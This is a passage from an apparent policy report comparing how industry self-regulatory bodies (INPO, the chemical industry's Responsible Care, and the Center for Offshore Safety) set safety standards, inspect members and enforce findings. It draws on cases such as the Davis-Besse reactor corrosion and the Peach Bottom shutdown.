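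Responsible Care covered a wider range of activities in less depth. Its ten principles were general commitments, and its six codes turned them into practices. The codes dealt with informing neighbours and preparing for emergencies, preventing pollution, running processes safely, protecting employees, distributing chemicals, and looking after products once customers had them. Each code contained around 15 practices, which gave companies considerable discretion. The distribution code, for example, required measures "appropriate to the risk level", which each company judged for itself. According to Nash, each member also had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress from 1998.

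The offshore standard, API's Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), dates from 1993 and is also a management-practice standard, but a more systematic one. The edition that the government adopted as the basis of SEMS has 13 elements, including analysing hazards, writing operating procedures and keeping equipment sound. Another element, "management of change", means working out the risks before altering equipment or the way people use it. An operator must have a method for each element but can largely design its own. The government later added four elements to SEMS, including a right for workers to stop a dangerous job.

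The National Commission thought RP 75 a reasonable starting point for a new institute. But once the government made RP 75 compulsory, following it no longer took a company beyond the legal minimum, as INPO's standards are meant to. COS has to encourage companies to go further through its guides to good practice, which they are mostly free to ignore. The law can also fall behind the industry's own standards. API published a new edition of RP 75 in 2019, written so that contractors and companies abroad could use it as well, but in 2022 the American rules still referred to the 2004 edition.

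Adopting industry standards as law causes another difficulty, because engineers write advice differently from legal requirements. In October 2010 a separate drilling rule changed "should" to "must" about 14,000 times in 80 API standards. Miller complained that the committees had deliberately left engineers a choice of methods, and that companies now faced requirements that were often contradictory and could be unsafe. The government did not clarify the rule until the week before he testified. He was defending API's interests, but any regulator that turns an industry standard into law faces the problem he described.

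### How two very different firms could meet the same requirement

Responsible Care's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". It ranked reducing waste at its source first, recycling or reusing it second, and treating it third. King and Lenox point out that the code specified no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices, giving up a particular solvent or redesigning its production.

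Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each produce 10,000 tonnes of waste a year. Alder saves an extra five tonnes of office paper every year but does not change its plant. Birch redesigns its processes and cuts its waste by 10 per cent a year.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Waste at the start** | 10,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| **Waste after five years** | 9,975 tonnes | 5,905 tonnes |
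| **Total reduction** | 0.25% | 41% |
| **Reduced waste every year?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Used the preferred method, reduction at source?** | Yes | Yes |

Both companies have met the requirement, although Birch has cut more than 160 times as much waste as Alder. Tonnage also understates the difference between them, because waste paper is much less dangerous than most chemical plant waste. A third company that treated 2,000 tonnes of toxic waste to make it harmless would have done far more good than Alder, but it would have used the method the code ranked last.

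King and Lenox warn that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders might learn something from the differences. Under Responsible Care, two member companies could make the same claim in the same words. If one of them later had an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

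A numerical target would distinguish the two. If the code had required a 20 per cent cut in five years, Birch would have passed easily and Alder would have failed. But a careful company that had made all the cheap cuts before the programme began might also have failed, while a wasteful competitor passed by mending a few leaks.

### Why use management-practice standards at all

Safety results can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. BP reported in 2009 that its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, but during that period an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Federal investigators found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as preventing falls and sprains, and had neglected the safety of the refining process. BP might have met an industry body's target for injuries despite this neglect.

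Major accidents are also too rare to serve as a target, since a badly run plant can go for decades without one. But an inspector can check whether a company has analysed its hazards or tested its emergency valves, and can require it to do so before anyone gets hurt.

A single numerical standard may not suit every company in a varied industry. A paint maker and a chlorine producer create different wastes and face different dangers, but both can be expected to know what they release and to plan for an emergency. Oil wells also differ in depth, pressure and rock, and oil companies make a similar argument about them. The argument suits the companies' interests, and API used it for years to oppose compulsory safety management.

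Companies can also learn from codes. A small company with no environmental specialists could use the Responsible Care codes as a list of things to do, and its managers could ask managers at larger firms how they had done them. Nash suggests that a code might also change what managers regard as their job. Under the product code, a manager who had thought only about the company's own site might begin to ask what customers did with the chemicals. This depends on managers taking the code seriously, which Alder's managers would not do.

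Founders can combine the two kinds of standard, as at INPO, which judges how people work and also tracks results. A chemical association could have let each member choose how to cut its waste, while requiring it to publish the tonnage and toxicity of what remained. Alder could still have done very little, but its neighbours could have seen that from the published figures.

Standards for management practices depend heavily on someone checking that companies follow them. Hastings and colleagues reviewed about 40 regulatory programmes, some run by governments and others by industries. They found that adopting a management system does not necessarily change a company's attitude to safety, but can improve its practices and results when there are enough independent checks. They also found that programmes in which companies certified themselves were often ineffective.

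## Inspecting the members

INPO's inspectors mainly watch people at work, while the outside firms that audit offshore oil and chemical companies examine the companies' management systems. Watching people takes longer than checking documents, but it can reveal problems that nobody has written down.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO was already visiting each plant about every two years in 2007, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Most evaluations were carried out by a team of 15 to 20 people. Roughly every six years, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators formed after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, reviewed the plant instead, with some reviewers from abroad. The two kinds of visit used similar methods because INPO runs the WANO centre that reviews American plants.

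In 2021 INPO replaced its own evaluations with "continuum site visits". A plant can now expect a WANO review about every four years and an INPO visit two years after each one. WANO review teams have traditionally had 18 to 25 people. INPO described the new system in January 2025, in its contribution to the NRC's national report.

The evaluators start work before the main visit. They study the plant's data, and some of them observe the plant at a busy time, such as a refuelling shutdown. They also use a simulator to test how operating crews handle abnormal conditions and emergencies. At the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's team discussed the results with senior managers and the operations and training staff, according to the Utilities Service Alliance's *No new Areas of Concern*.

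In 2007, inspection teams included senior reactor operators and other staff from different utilities, someone from the host utility, and an executive adviser from the industry. They looked at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and at matters that involved several departments, such as safety culture. Visits usually lasted two weeks. According to the union branch IBEW Local 97 (2021), 20 evaluators at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York in 2021 followed jobs done by every group on the site and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement.

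The new site visits can be much smaller, with a basic team of four people: the INPO employee who monitors the plant all year, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the final meeting, and one person from the industry. INPO adds others if the plant's performance gives it reason to.

Plant managers have several chances to dispute the findings. In a trial at Prairie Island in Minnesota, the full team spent a week at the plant, then a week in Atlanta reviewing what it had gathered and starting the report. A smaller team returned for a third week to check the findings, according to the Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019). The gap presumably gave managers time to produce evidence of any errors. Between visits, INPO's monitoring staff discuss the plant's problems with the executive in charge of the site.

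At the end of a visit, INPO presents the results to the utility's chief executive. Evaluators may add impressions they cannot fully document, hoping the company will deal with a problem before it affects the plant. As of 2007, the utility then replied in writing to each area for improvement and committed to specific corrections, which INPO included in the final report.

The chief executive also learns the plant's overall rating. This practice dates from 1983, when INPO gave chief executives a set of indicators for each plant, including a judgement of its overall performance. INPO's team managers and senior staff based that judgement on the evaluations. The board then agreed that INPO should give chief executives such a judgement privately after every evaluation. INPO eventually turned it into a number from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the plant's margin of safety is substantially reduced).

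In 2007 INPO said that plants rated 1 or 2 had strong leaders, criticised their own work and kept their equipment in very good order. Plants rated 3 or 4 might have broad equipment problems or staff who lacked basic knowledge. No plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. The union branch at Nine Mile Point described the scale as running from 1 to 4, perhaps because its members had never heard of a plant getting a 5. INPO would attribute the lack of 5s to improvement at the plants, since the number rated 1 or 2 had held roughly steady while its standards rose. Outsiders cannot easily check this because INPO keeps the ratings confidential.

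A poor rating can raise a utility's insurance costs and embarrass its chief executive. INPO also follows up on individual findings, and the next team to visit checks whether the corrections worked. Since 2014 it has monitored plants between visits as well. By 2025 each monitoring leader was responsible for about six plants and sent the plants' managers a performance summary twice a quarter. Plants that INPO considers higher risk get more attention and need a recovery plan.

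Utilities know roughly what evaluators will look for, and they prepare. One group of plants worked together on an INPO report about how operators monitor the reactor core. According to the Utilities Service Alliance, three of them then had evaluations with no adverse findings on the subject, and all three thought the preparation might have made the difference. The prospect of inspection may have made the plants safer by leading operators to monitor the core more carefully, or the plants may just have learned how to satisfy the evaluators.

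### How an offshore audit works

The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement requires offshore operators to have their safety and environmental management systems audited every three years. The operator chooses and pays the audit firm. Before accrediting a firm, the Center for Offshore Safety checks that it has competent auditors and suitable procedures. The audit team's leader must come from the accredited firm and have no affiliation with the operator, but the other members may be the operator's employees.

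Auditors read the operator's documents, interview its staff and visit some of its offshore sites to check whether it has put each required element of SEMS into practice. The operator must send BSEE the audit report within 60 days, with a plan for correcting any deficiencies. BSEE can order an extra audit if its own inspections or an accident raise concerns.

An auditor who depends on an operator for future work has a reason to be lenient, because an operator that dislikes a harsh report can choose another accredited firm next time. COS could discourage leniency by withdrawing accreditation from careless firms, but oil companies sit on its board, so the industry being audited helps oversee the accreditor. INPO's inspectors also depend on the industry for money, but a utility can't replace them with a team it likes better.

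### Judging what workers know and do

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* (2012), a National Academies committee of experts urged BSEE to use these audits to judge workers' attitudes and actions rather than paperwork. The committee argued that if inspectors penalise companies for missing forms, companies will concentrate on the forms.

A written system doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. The committee pointed to airlines that flew the same equipment, with very similar written procedures, and yet differed by a factor of about 40 in the risk to passengers. In the National Academies' *Role of SEMS in Establishing a Culture of Safety*, it suggested five questions for an auditor:

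- Does the company have a complete plan?
- Would the plan reduce the risks if people followed it, and has the company provided the resources?
- Do the workers know about it?
- Can they carry it out, and do they?
- Is it making the operation safer?

An auditor can answer the first question at a desk, but the others require evidence from the work itself. To check the rule that any worker may stop a dangerous job, an auditor could read the policy and confirm that everyone had signed it. A better auditor would ask a crane operator when anyone last stopped a lift and how the supervisor reacted.

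BSEE's inspectors spent much of their time travelling, which left little for inspections. To avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, they generally could not travel on an operator's helicopter, eat its food or stay overnight in its quarters. All the other offshore regulators the committee consulted used operators' transport and accommodation, and thought that time offshore was essential to understanding a crew's attitude to safety. The committee asked BSEE to reconsider its restrictions. It also wanted inspectors and auditors to have different training, since someone who is good at checking equipment may not know how to assess a management system.

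The committee thought a company's own auditors could do better than outsiders if they were truly independent of the operation, because insiders knew the work and managers would feel responsible for the results. A COS representative said that if BSEE required outside audits, his company would do them in addition to its internal ones. Small companies without enough staff would still need outsiders.

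In 2013 BSEE decided to require an audit team leader from an outside firm but allow the operator's employees to join the team, which keeps some of the inside knowledge that the committee valued. The committee had relied largely on the experience of its members and other regulators, and had no data comparing the results of internal and external audits. It also acknowledged that nobody would know whether SEMS improved safety culture until there were trends to analyse.

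### Responsible Care's move from self-assessment to certification

Under Responsible Care's original system of self-assessment, each member reported on its progress every year and its chief executive signed the report. This made a senior person answerable for it, but a chief executive with many plants had to rely on plant managers' assessments of their own work.

Outside verification was available from 1994 but optional, so a company with something to hide could avoid it. In the mid-2000s the association made certification compulsory. Members now have to hire an outside auditor, who visits the company's headquarters and a selection of its plants over a three-year cycle. A company may choose a certificate for Responsible Care alone or one that also covers ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management.

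The auditor certifies that the company has and uses a management system that meets the association's specification. This means the company has identified its risks, set goals, made people responsible for them, checked the results and corrected what went wrong. The auditor does not certify that the company's emissions are low or that its plants are unlikely to explode. A single audit also cannot show whether certified companies as a group went on to pollute less or have fewer accidents, because that is a statistical question.

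To be certified, Alder, the invented company that met the pollution code by saving office paper, would have to show an auditor how it had ranked its environmental risks. A good auditor would ask why paper came ahead of toxic waste. But if Alder produced a plausible ranking and met its own modest goals, it could still get a certificate.

| | INPO evaluation | SEMS audit | Responsible Care certification |
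|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors** | INPO staff and people on loan from other utilities | A firm accredited by COS, sometimes with the operator's own staff | An outside auditing firm |
| **Who chooses them** | INPO | The operator | The chemical company |
| **Frequency** | About every two years, alternating with WANO reviews | Every three years | A three-year cycle |
| **What they judge** | How the plant compares with INPO's standards of excellence | Whether the operator has and uses the required elements | Whether the management system meets the association's specification |
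| **Result** | Findings and a rating from 1 to 5 | Findings and a plan for correcting deficiencies, both sent to BSEE | A certificate |

### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

Even frequent inspections can miss a serious danger. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor. The nozzle tipped over, although more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Acid had eaten a cavity through the steel of the reactor's lid, or head. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the cooling water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

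The acid came from cooling water that had leaked through a crack in the nozzle. The water contains boron, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and it left boric acid on the head. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, as Three Mile Island did. GAO, the audit office of Congress, called the incident the most serious safety issue the industry had faced since that accident.

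Signs of a leak had been appearing for years. Staff found boric acid on the head during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000. Between November 1998 and February 2002 they had to clean acid off the coolers in the reactor building 28 times while the plant was running. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, sometimes needed changing every day. In 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown material. A laboratory found that it contained iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak.

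In the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, an NRC task force found that the plant's managers had put a lot of effort into the symptoms of the leak and too little into finding it. In 1990, engineers had proposed cutting openings in the structure above the reactor vessel head so that they could inspect and clean the head properly. The company cancelled the plan, revived it in 1994 and then put it off at least 11 times. The engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

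During the shutdown in 2000, workers tried to wash the acid off the head. After one day someone took the equipment away without consulting the engineer in charge, and some managers knew that acid remained. The plant's own auditors still praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the head was thoroughly cleaned. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes of it. Their mistake is a warning about the internal audits that a National Academies committee later favoured, although the committee insisted on independent auditors and committed managers.

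The NRC had rated the plant's maintenance and engineering "superior" in 1997. Its senior inspector at the site learned of the acid on the head in 2000 but did not investigate or tell his supervisor. Another NRC inspector was observing tests of a weld on the head in the same week that staff filmed heavy deposits there, but later could not remember seeing any acid. A manager at the regional office had been noting the clogged filters and dirty coolers in a logbook for about three years, but nobody connected these signs.

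The regional office was also busy with plants it considered worse. In 1993, the NRC had accepted the industry's assurance that routine checks for acid would reveal this kind of leak before it did serious damage. In late 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the agency wanted Davis-Besse to inspect its own by the end of the year and began preparing an order to shut it down. The company persuaded the NRC to let the plant run until 16 February.

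INPO's role is harder to establish because its reports on individual plants are confidential. If it kept to its usual timetable, teams from INPO or WANO visited Davis-Besse two or three times while the signs were accumulating. The NRC task force mentions "third-party reviews" that noted the plant's long history of leaks and an earlier case of acid damage to a valve, but did not connect the leaks and damage with the other symptoms. INPO may have written some of these reviews. Outsiders can't tell whether its evaluators missed the danger or could not get the company to deal with it. Anyone founding a similar body would need to know which, because better inspectors would solve only the first problem.

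INPO called the event a defining moment for the industry. In 2002 it issued a report on Davis-Besse that told every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, periodically assess its own respect for safety, and investigate any abnormal condition it could not readily explain. INPO's teams then checked what each plant had done. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for acid corrosion and cracking in reactors of the same type as Davis-Besse. It published its principles of safety culture in 2004 and added them to its evaluation standards the next year.

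By 2007, in INPO's own assessment, plants were finding damage before leaks began and investigating small leaks more persistently. Utilities had also changed their inspection methods and replaced some parts. In 2004 GAO had criticized the regulator, the NRC, for proposing nothing to help it spot early signs of declining safety at a plant.

Davis-Besse is also a reason to question INPO's present practice of sending smaller teams to plants that perform well, since the NRC gave Davis-Besse less attention partly because of its good reputation. INPO can now watch each plant's data all year, and a record of clogged filters might lead it to send more people, but only if somebody recognised what the clogging meant.

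### How to recognise a searching inspection

An outsider who can read an inspection report should look for descriptions of people at work. If the inspectors watched a repair or questioned a night shift, the report will probably contain details that the company's own paperwork would not. A reader could have exposed the problem with the Davis-Besse auditors' praise for the cleaning by asking whether any of them had seen the reactor head afterwards.

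How long inspectors spend with ordinary workers is another useful clue, and an outsider may be able to find this out even when the report is secret. A body should be able to say how many inspectors it sends, how long they stay, and how many have done the job they are inspecting. It should also be willing to say whether inspectors can talk to workers without a manager present.

Inspectors can learn more from successive reports on a plant than from any single report. If the same fault keeps coming back, or the company repeatedly postpones a repair, they should ask why. A report that lists a leaking valve, a clogged filter and a dirty cooler as three minor defects can be accurate and still miss a hole in the reactor.

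The number of findings by itself is a poor measure of how good an inspection was. An inspector can fill pages with minor faults such as missing signatures, and a very good inspector may find little wrong at a well-run plant. A large scheme in which no member ever does badly is more suspicious, especially if companies choose their own auditors. In that case, the scheme's managers should be able to point to an auditor they have disciplined or a certificate they have refused.

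Outsiders can sometimes compare two inspectors' opinions of the same plant. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations of 56 nuclear facilities with the government's and reported many discrepancies. The NRC replied that such comparisons could mislead, because it checked whether plants were safe while INPO also measured them against rising standards of excellence. That is a fair point about the overall verdicts, but it is less persuasive if one inspector has described a specific danger that the other never mentions. Agreement between inspectors doesn't prove that a plant is safe either, since both the NRC and the plant's own auditors had been satisfied at Davis-Besse.

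## Making members act on what inspectors find

None of the three bodies has the legal power to make a member repair a fault or replace a manager, so they have to rely on pressure, from offers of help to expulsion. INPO has used most of these methods. The chemical association has mainly used advice and embarrassment, and COS leaves enforcement largely to the government.

### Advice, then embarrassment

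INPO usually starts by offering help. If a plant has trouble with a particular kind of maintenance, INPO sends a team that includes someone from another plant who does that work especially well, then gives the utility a written report. According to the NRC's national report, utilities usually ask for these visits, but INPO can also suggest them, and the weakest plants get priority.

Advice may be enough for managers who want to improve but don't know how. The CMA, the chemical association, also gave advice, and by the late 1990s it was contacting members that seemed slow to put Responsible Care into practice. But it let companies "move at the pace that's right for them", in the words of a CMA publication that King and Lenox quote, so a manager who disliked the advice could presumably put it off for years.

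If advice fails, INPO can embarrass the chief executive in front of other chief executives. At a conference each year, INPO's president takes them into a private room and tells them every site's rating. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of the 66 sites had the top rating of 1, and seven to ten sites had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant rated 4 had to explain the rating there and then. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO congratulated the plants rated 1 at a larger dinner, and one former executive compared the honour to an Academy Award.

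In Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a former Exelon manager describes the private session a little differently, as a forced ranking from best to worst. A ranking always puts some plant last, even if it is perfectly safe. Under a rating system every plant can do well, but a lenient body can also give everyone a good mark.

Embarrassment works best in a small group like INPO's, where chief executives with good plants could also offer to lend staff to the others. The CMA also thought shame was its most effective tool, and held thousands of meetings and other events a year where members could press one another. But it had many more members, and while their results were secret even from each other, executives would often not have known whom to press. COS publishes its members' safety data only in combined form, so a company can compare itself with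 the average but can't tell from the figures which companies are doing badly.

### Going to the board

Pressure from other executives at the November conference may not be enough to make a chief executive act, so INPO's policy allows it to go to the utility's board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. INPO can do this if a utility ignores it, can't or won't fix a serious safety problem, keeps performing badly, or has training programmes that lose their accreditation or are put on probation. INPO's chief executive first deals with the utility's chief executive and goes to the board only if necessary.

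INPO's best-known use of this power concerned Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two reactors that Philadelphia Electric operated. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that managers and supervisors there were widely unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers believed that if they enforced high standards, someone higher up might overrule them. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, attached these findings to a letter of January 1988, now in the NRC's public files, in which he set out the history of the case. The company received many warnings before the NRC finally shut the plant:

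| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| **December 1984** | Evaluation finds declining performance; INPO tells the two top executives | |
| **December 1985 – January 1986** | Early evaluation; rating of 5, the lowest; two letters to the chief executive | |
| **April – May 1986** | Private meeting with the top executives after an error with control rods; a visit to check progress; another letter | |
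| **June 1986** | | Critical assessment; $200,000 penalty; letter to the chief executive |
| **August 1986** | | Senior officials meet the company |
| **October – November 1986** | Another early evaluation; rating of 4 | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |

Philadelphia Electric responded with an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986, and it reorganised its nuclear management. In late 1986 it also hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the engineers. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC.

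On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, later explained at an NRC meeting that investigators had found pervasive inattentiveness among control room operators, and that the company had failed to correct it. People the company interviewed described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands. At least one recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

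The company removed the plant manager, shift superintendents and operators from their jobs. At its request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC in August without properly consulting the panel. That month, Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company's basic approach to managing nuclear plants had not changed, and that any improvements probably wouldn't last. In September the company's executives told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant. The commissioners did not accept this, and INPO rated the plant 5 again. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

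Pate wrote to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the situation at Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but held the company's head office responsible overall, where apparently nobody had been held to account. He warned that operators would conclude that the company had made them scapegoats. He wanted every director to see the letter, and INPO asked the company to share it with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's most senior officials.

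John Austin, the company's president, sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility, although he thought it raised no new issues of substance. He resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019), a Pennsylvania watchdog group. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. In September 1988, almost a year and a half after the order, the plant was still shut. Zech promised in a letter that it would stay shut until the NRC was satisfied it was safe.

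### What the NRC added at Peach Bottom

The National Commission on the oil spill treats Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's power, and says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate instead attributes the shutdown order to reports from the General Electric engineers that operators were sleeping. He first mentions the sleeping in his entry for the shutdown, so INPO may not have known about it before then, even though it had evaluated the plant three times in two years.

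INPO's private pressure on the Peach Bottom nuclear plant failed for more than two years. The National Commission reported in 2011 that an INPO rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom received a 5 in 1986 and kept operating for more than a year. At first, the regulator's $200,000 penalty and a private meeting with the NRC's chairman had no more visible effect than INPO's letters.

The shutdown order was different because the company could not put it off and because a closed plant costs its owner money every day. Philadelphia Electric had to find replacement power and could not be sure of passing the extra cost on to customers. In a case before the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), the state's consumer advocate and the commission's own trial staff objected to letting it do so.

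Nine months after the order, though, the executives were still in charge and still inclined to blame the plant. INPO had evaluated Peach Bottom year after year and could show the board that the same faults kept returning, whoever was on shift. Directors may also have found this criticism harder to dismiss because it came from their own industry. But the NRC had already reached much the same view of the head office, and Austin resigned only five days after sending the NRC the letter, which soon became public. Public embarrassment may have contributed as much to his resignation as INPO's influence with the board.

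World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders told the National Commission it had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them. These may be better examples of INPO succeeding by itself, but even then a utility would have known that the NRC could order what INPO was only recommending.

Pate also criticised the company for responding to pressure by adding more people to check on everybody else. It planned to put quality inspectors on every shift, expand its review board, hire outside experts and create more groups to oversee the checking. He accepted that some of this was necessary, but thought that managers would take so much checking as a sign that their superiors had no faith in them, and that it would be harder to hold any one manager responsible. An industry body reviewing a member's recovery plan should therefore ask who will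 lose their job if the plan fails.

### How the nuclear insurer uses INPO

INPO's members also face pressure from their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. In 1984, as a condition of insurance, the insurer asked Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send it every evaluation report. According to the NRC's national report, the insurer's members still authorise INPO to share these reports. The insurer reads them for anything that might affect whether it can insure the members. The National Commission wrote that the insurer could look at the ratings in INPO's office but could not have copies, so it probably received the written reports without the numerical ratings.

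The insurance terms for the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, are public because the plant had to send them to its regulator. The policy enclosed with *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015) covers up to $1.5 billion of damage for an annual premium of $4.8 million. It ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels the company's membership and the insurer does not hear about it within five business days. If the insurer hears in time, the policy continues, but the insurer's board can cancel it on 60 days' notice.

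An owner that lost this insurance would have to find a new insurer or break a federal rule. The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up the reactor after an accident, and only this insurer provides it. The Price-Anderson scheme, which pays for harm to the public, is separate.

The effect of ratings on premiums is probably much weaker. The National Commission called the financial incentive to follow INPO's recommendations tremendous, but it did not say how much a good rating saves. Even if a bad rating doubled the South Texas premium, the owners would pay less than $5 million more a year. A reactor producing 1,250 megawatts and selling its power at $35 a megawatt-hour would lose that much revenue in five days of shutdown.

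Besides relying on INPO, the insurer has its own safety standards and can send its own evaluators. If a plant breaks a mandatory standard, the insurer can raise the premium or the deductible, the part of any loss that the owner must bear. If it finds a dangerous condition, it can ask the owner to take the equipment out of service, and suspend the relevant cover at once if the owner refuses. It can also suspend cover if the NRC orders a reactor to shut down, so the owner may then have to satisfy both the regulator and the insurer.

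### Reporting a member to the regulator

If INPO finds something a utility must report to the NRC, it tells the utility's managers first so that they can report it themselves. If they don't report a violation of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it. This gives managers a strong reason to report problems themselves, so INPO usually doesn't have to inform on its members.

But a plant can perform badly without breaking a rule. INPO's standards are higher than the law's, so a utility could get a poor rating for weak leadership and have nothing it was obliged to report. The National Commission found that INPO also notified the NRC when it discovered serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox wrote in 2000 that INPO had twice chosen to reveal its own assessment to the NRC, which then inspected the plants and ordered one to shut down. They did not name the plants. If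 one was Peach Bottom, their order of events does not match Pate's, because he asked the company to share his letter only after the shutdown.

COS does not have to decide whether to pass audit results to the regulator, because operators must send them to BSEE anyway. Under the SEMS rules, BSEE can cite an operator for failings in its safety system, fine it, or begin proceedings to disqualify it from operating offshore. COS can discipline the auditors it accredits, but it can do little to an operator, which has the same legal duties whether or not it is a member. Losing membership would not make an operator unusual either, since most have never joined.

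### Expulsion

The CMA's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company whose operations were persistently inconsistent with Responsible Care. It had not expelled any company for this when King and Lenox published their study in 2000, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had still expelled none by 2002. In 2011 the National Commission noted that the association could expel members but gave no example, and instead credited pressure from executives at leading companies.

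The association gained more power over its members when it began ranking them and later made certification compulsory, because a company that cannot get its certificate has failed a clear test. The number of expulsions may understate the pressure on members, since a company that expects to be expelled can resign first.

INPO can suspend a member but seems never to have suspended a licensed operator, since all of them have been members continuously. A self-regulatory body has good reasons to hesitate to expel a member, because an expelled company stops paying dues and no longer has to let inspectors in, but its accidents can still damage the other companies. Expulsion is a more useful threat in the nuclear industry because a utility could also lose its insurance.

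### What antitrust law allows

When an industry body punishes a member, the member's competitors are often acting together against it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the CMA's board had limited control over its members.

A joint penalty can be illegal even if its purpose is worthy. In 1941 the Supreme Court found a scheme run by the Fashion Originators' Guild unlawful. The guild was a group of dress manufacturers that wanted to stop other firms copying their designs. It sent people into shops to look for copies, organised a boycott of shops that sold them, audited its members' books and fined those who broke its rules. It also had a tribunal to hear appeals. In a later case, a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would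 lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected that argument in 1978.

Expelling a member does not automatically violate antitrust law. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply company without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the company would normally have to show that the expulsion harmed competition. The Court would be stricter with the cooperative if it had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete.

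Companies have little reason to fear expulsion unless they need membership to stay in business, but if they do need it, expelling them carries more legal risk because a court will also treat the loss of membership as serious. The nuclear insurer's rule may be easier to defend because it lets a utility arrange equally good oversight elsewhere, at least in principle.

A fair procedure also helps an industry body defend its penalties in court. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why or hearing his side. An industry body can reduce the risk of a similar ruling by publishing its safety criteria, telling a member exactly what it has done wrong and allowing an appeal. People from outside the industry could decide the appeal, just as outsiders hold the majority on INPO's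 training accreditation panels.

The members should also avoid agreeing on anything beyond safety. Competitors who jointly decide to close a plant also reduce supply, which can raise prices, so it is legally safer for the body to state the danger and leave the owner or the government to close the plant. Similarly, a chemical association can withdraw a company's certificate, but its members should not agree to stop buying from that company. A customer takes much less legal risk if it makes that decision alone.

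Founders can avoid much of the antitrust risk by leaving the heaviest penalties to the government. Companies may generally report a competitor's violations to a regulator, and a regulator that suspends a licence is using its own legal powers. Founders can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge their plans. A favourable answer does not stop a private company from suing, and a member facing expulsion may well want to do so.

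## Deciding what regulators and the public may see

A company will usually tell inspectors more if it trusts them to keep the information confidential. But if an industry body keeps everything secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is strict or lax, since a lax body can give the public the same assurances as a strict one.

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports the reasons INPO officials gave congressional auditors for preferring secrecy. They argued that if INPO's reports became public, employees would be less frank and utilities would defend themselves instead of looking for faults. A utility might also aim only to meet legal requirements, so that nobody could publicly criticise it for missing a higher standard. These were predictions by an organisation with an interest in secrecy, and appeal judges who asked for evidence of them were twice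 dissatisfied with what they got.

### How INPO spreads the lessons of an event

INPO's staff collect reports of equipment failures and mistakes at nuclear plants, pick out those that could happen elsewhere, and send their analysis to every member. Nobody did this after a valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977. INPO called the programme the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network until 2010, when it became INPO Operating Experience. The NRC endorsed it in a 1982 letter to the industry, partly because each utility would not need a large staff to sift through the raw reports.

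INPO can also warn the industry sooner than the government does. In June 1989 poor drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. While trying to clear the fault, the maintenance crew put a cable in the wrong place. Two of the reactor's pumps lost power, and the plant had to shut down. INPO sent its members a report in September. NRC staff did not see a need to alert the industry until December, and they dropped their own notice when they found that INPO had already sent one.

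Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's are not public. GAO found that the NRC had dropped about 12 notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC was issuing about 90 a year, so it withheld roughly one in 16 of those it might have published. The public could still read the utilities' legally required reports of most of these events, but could not learn that experts thought other plants might have the same problem.

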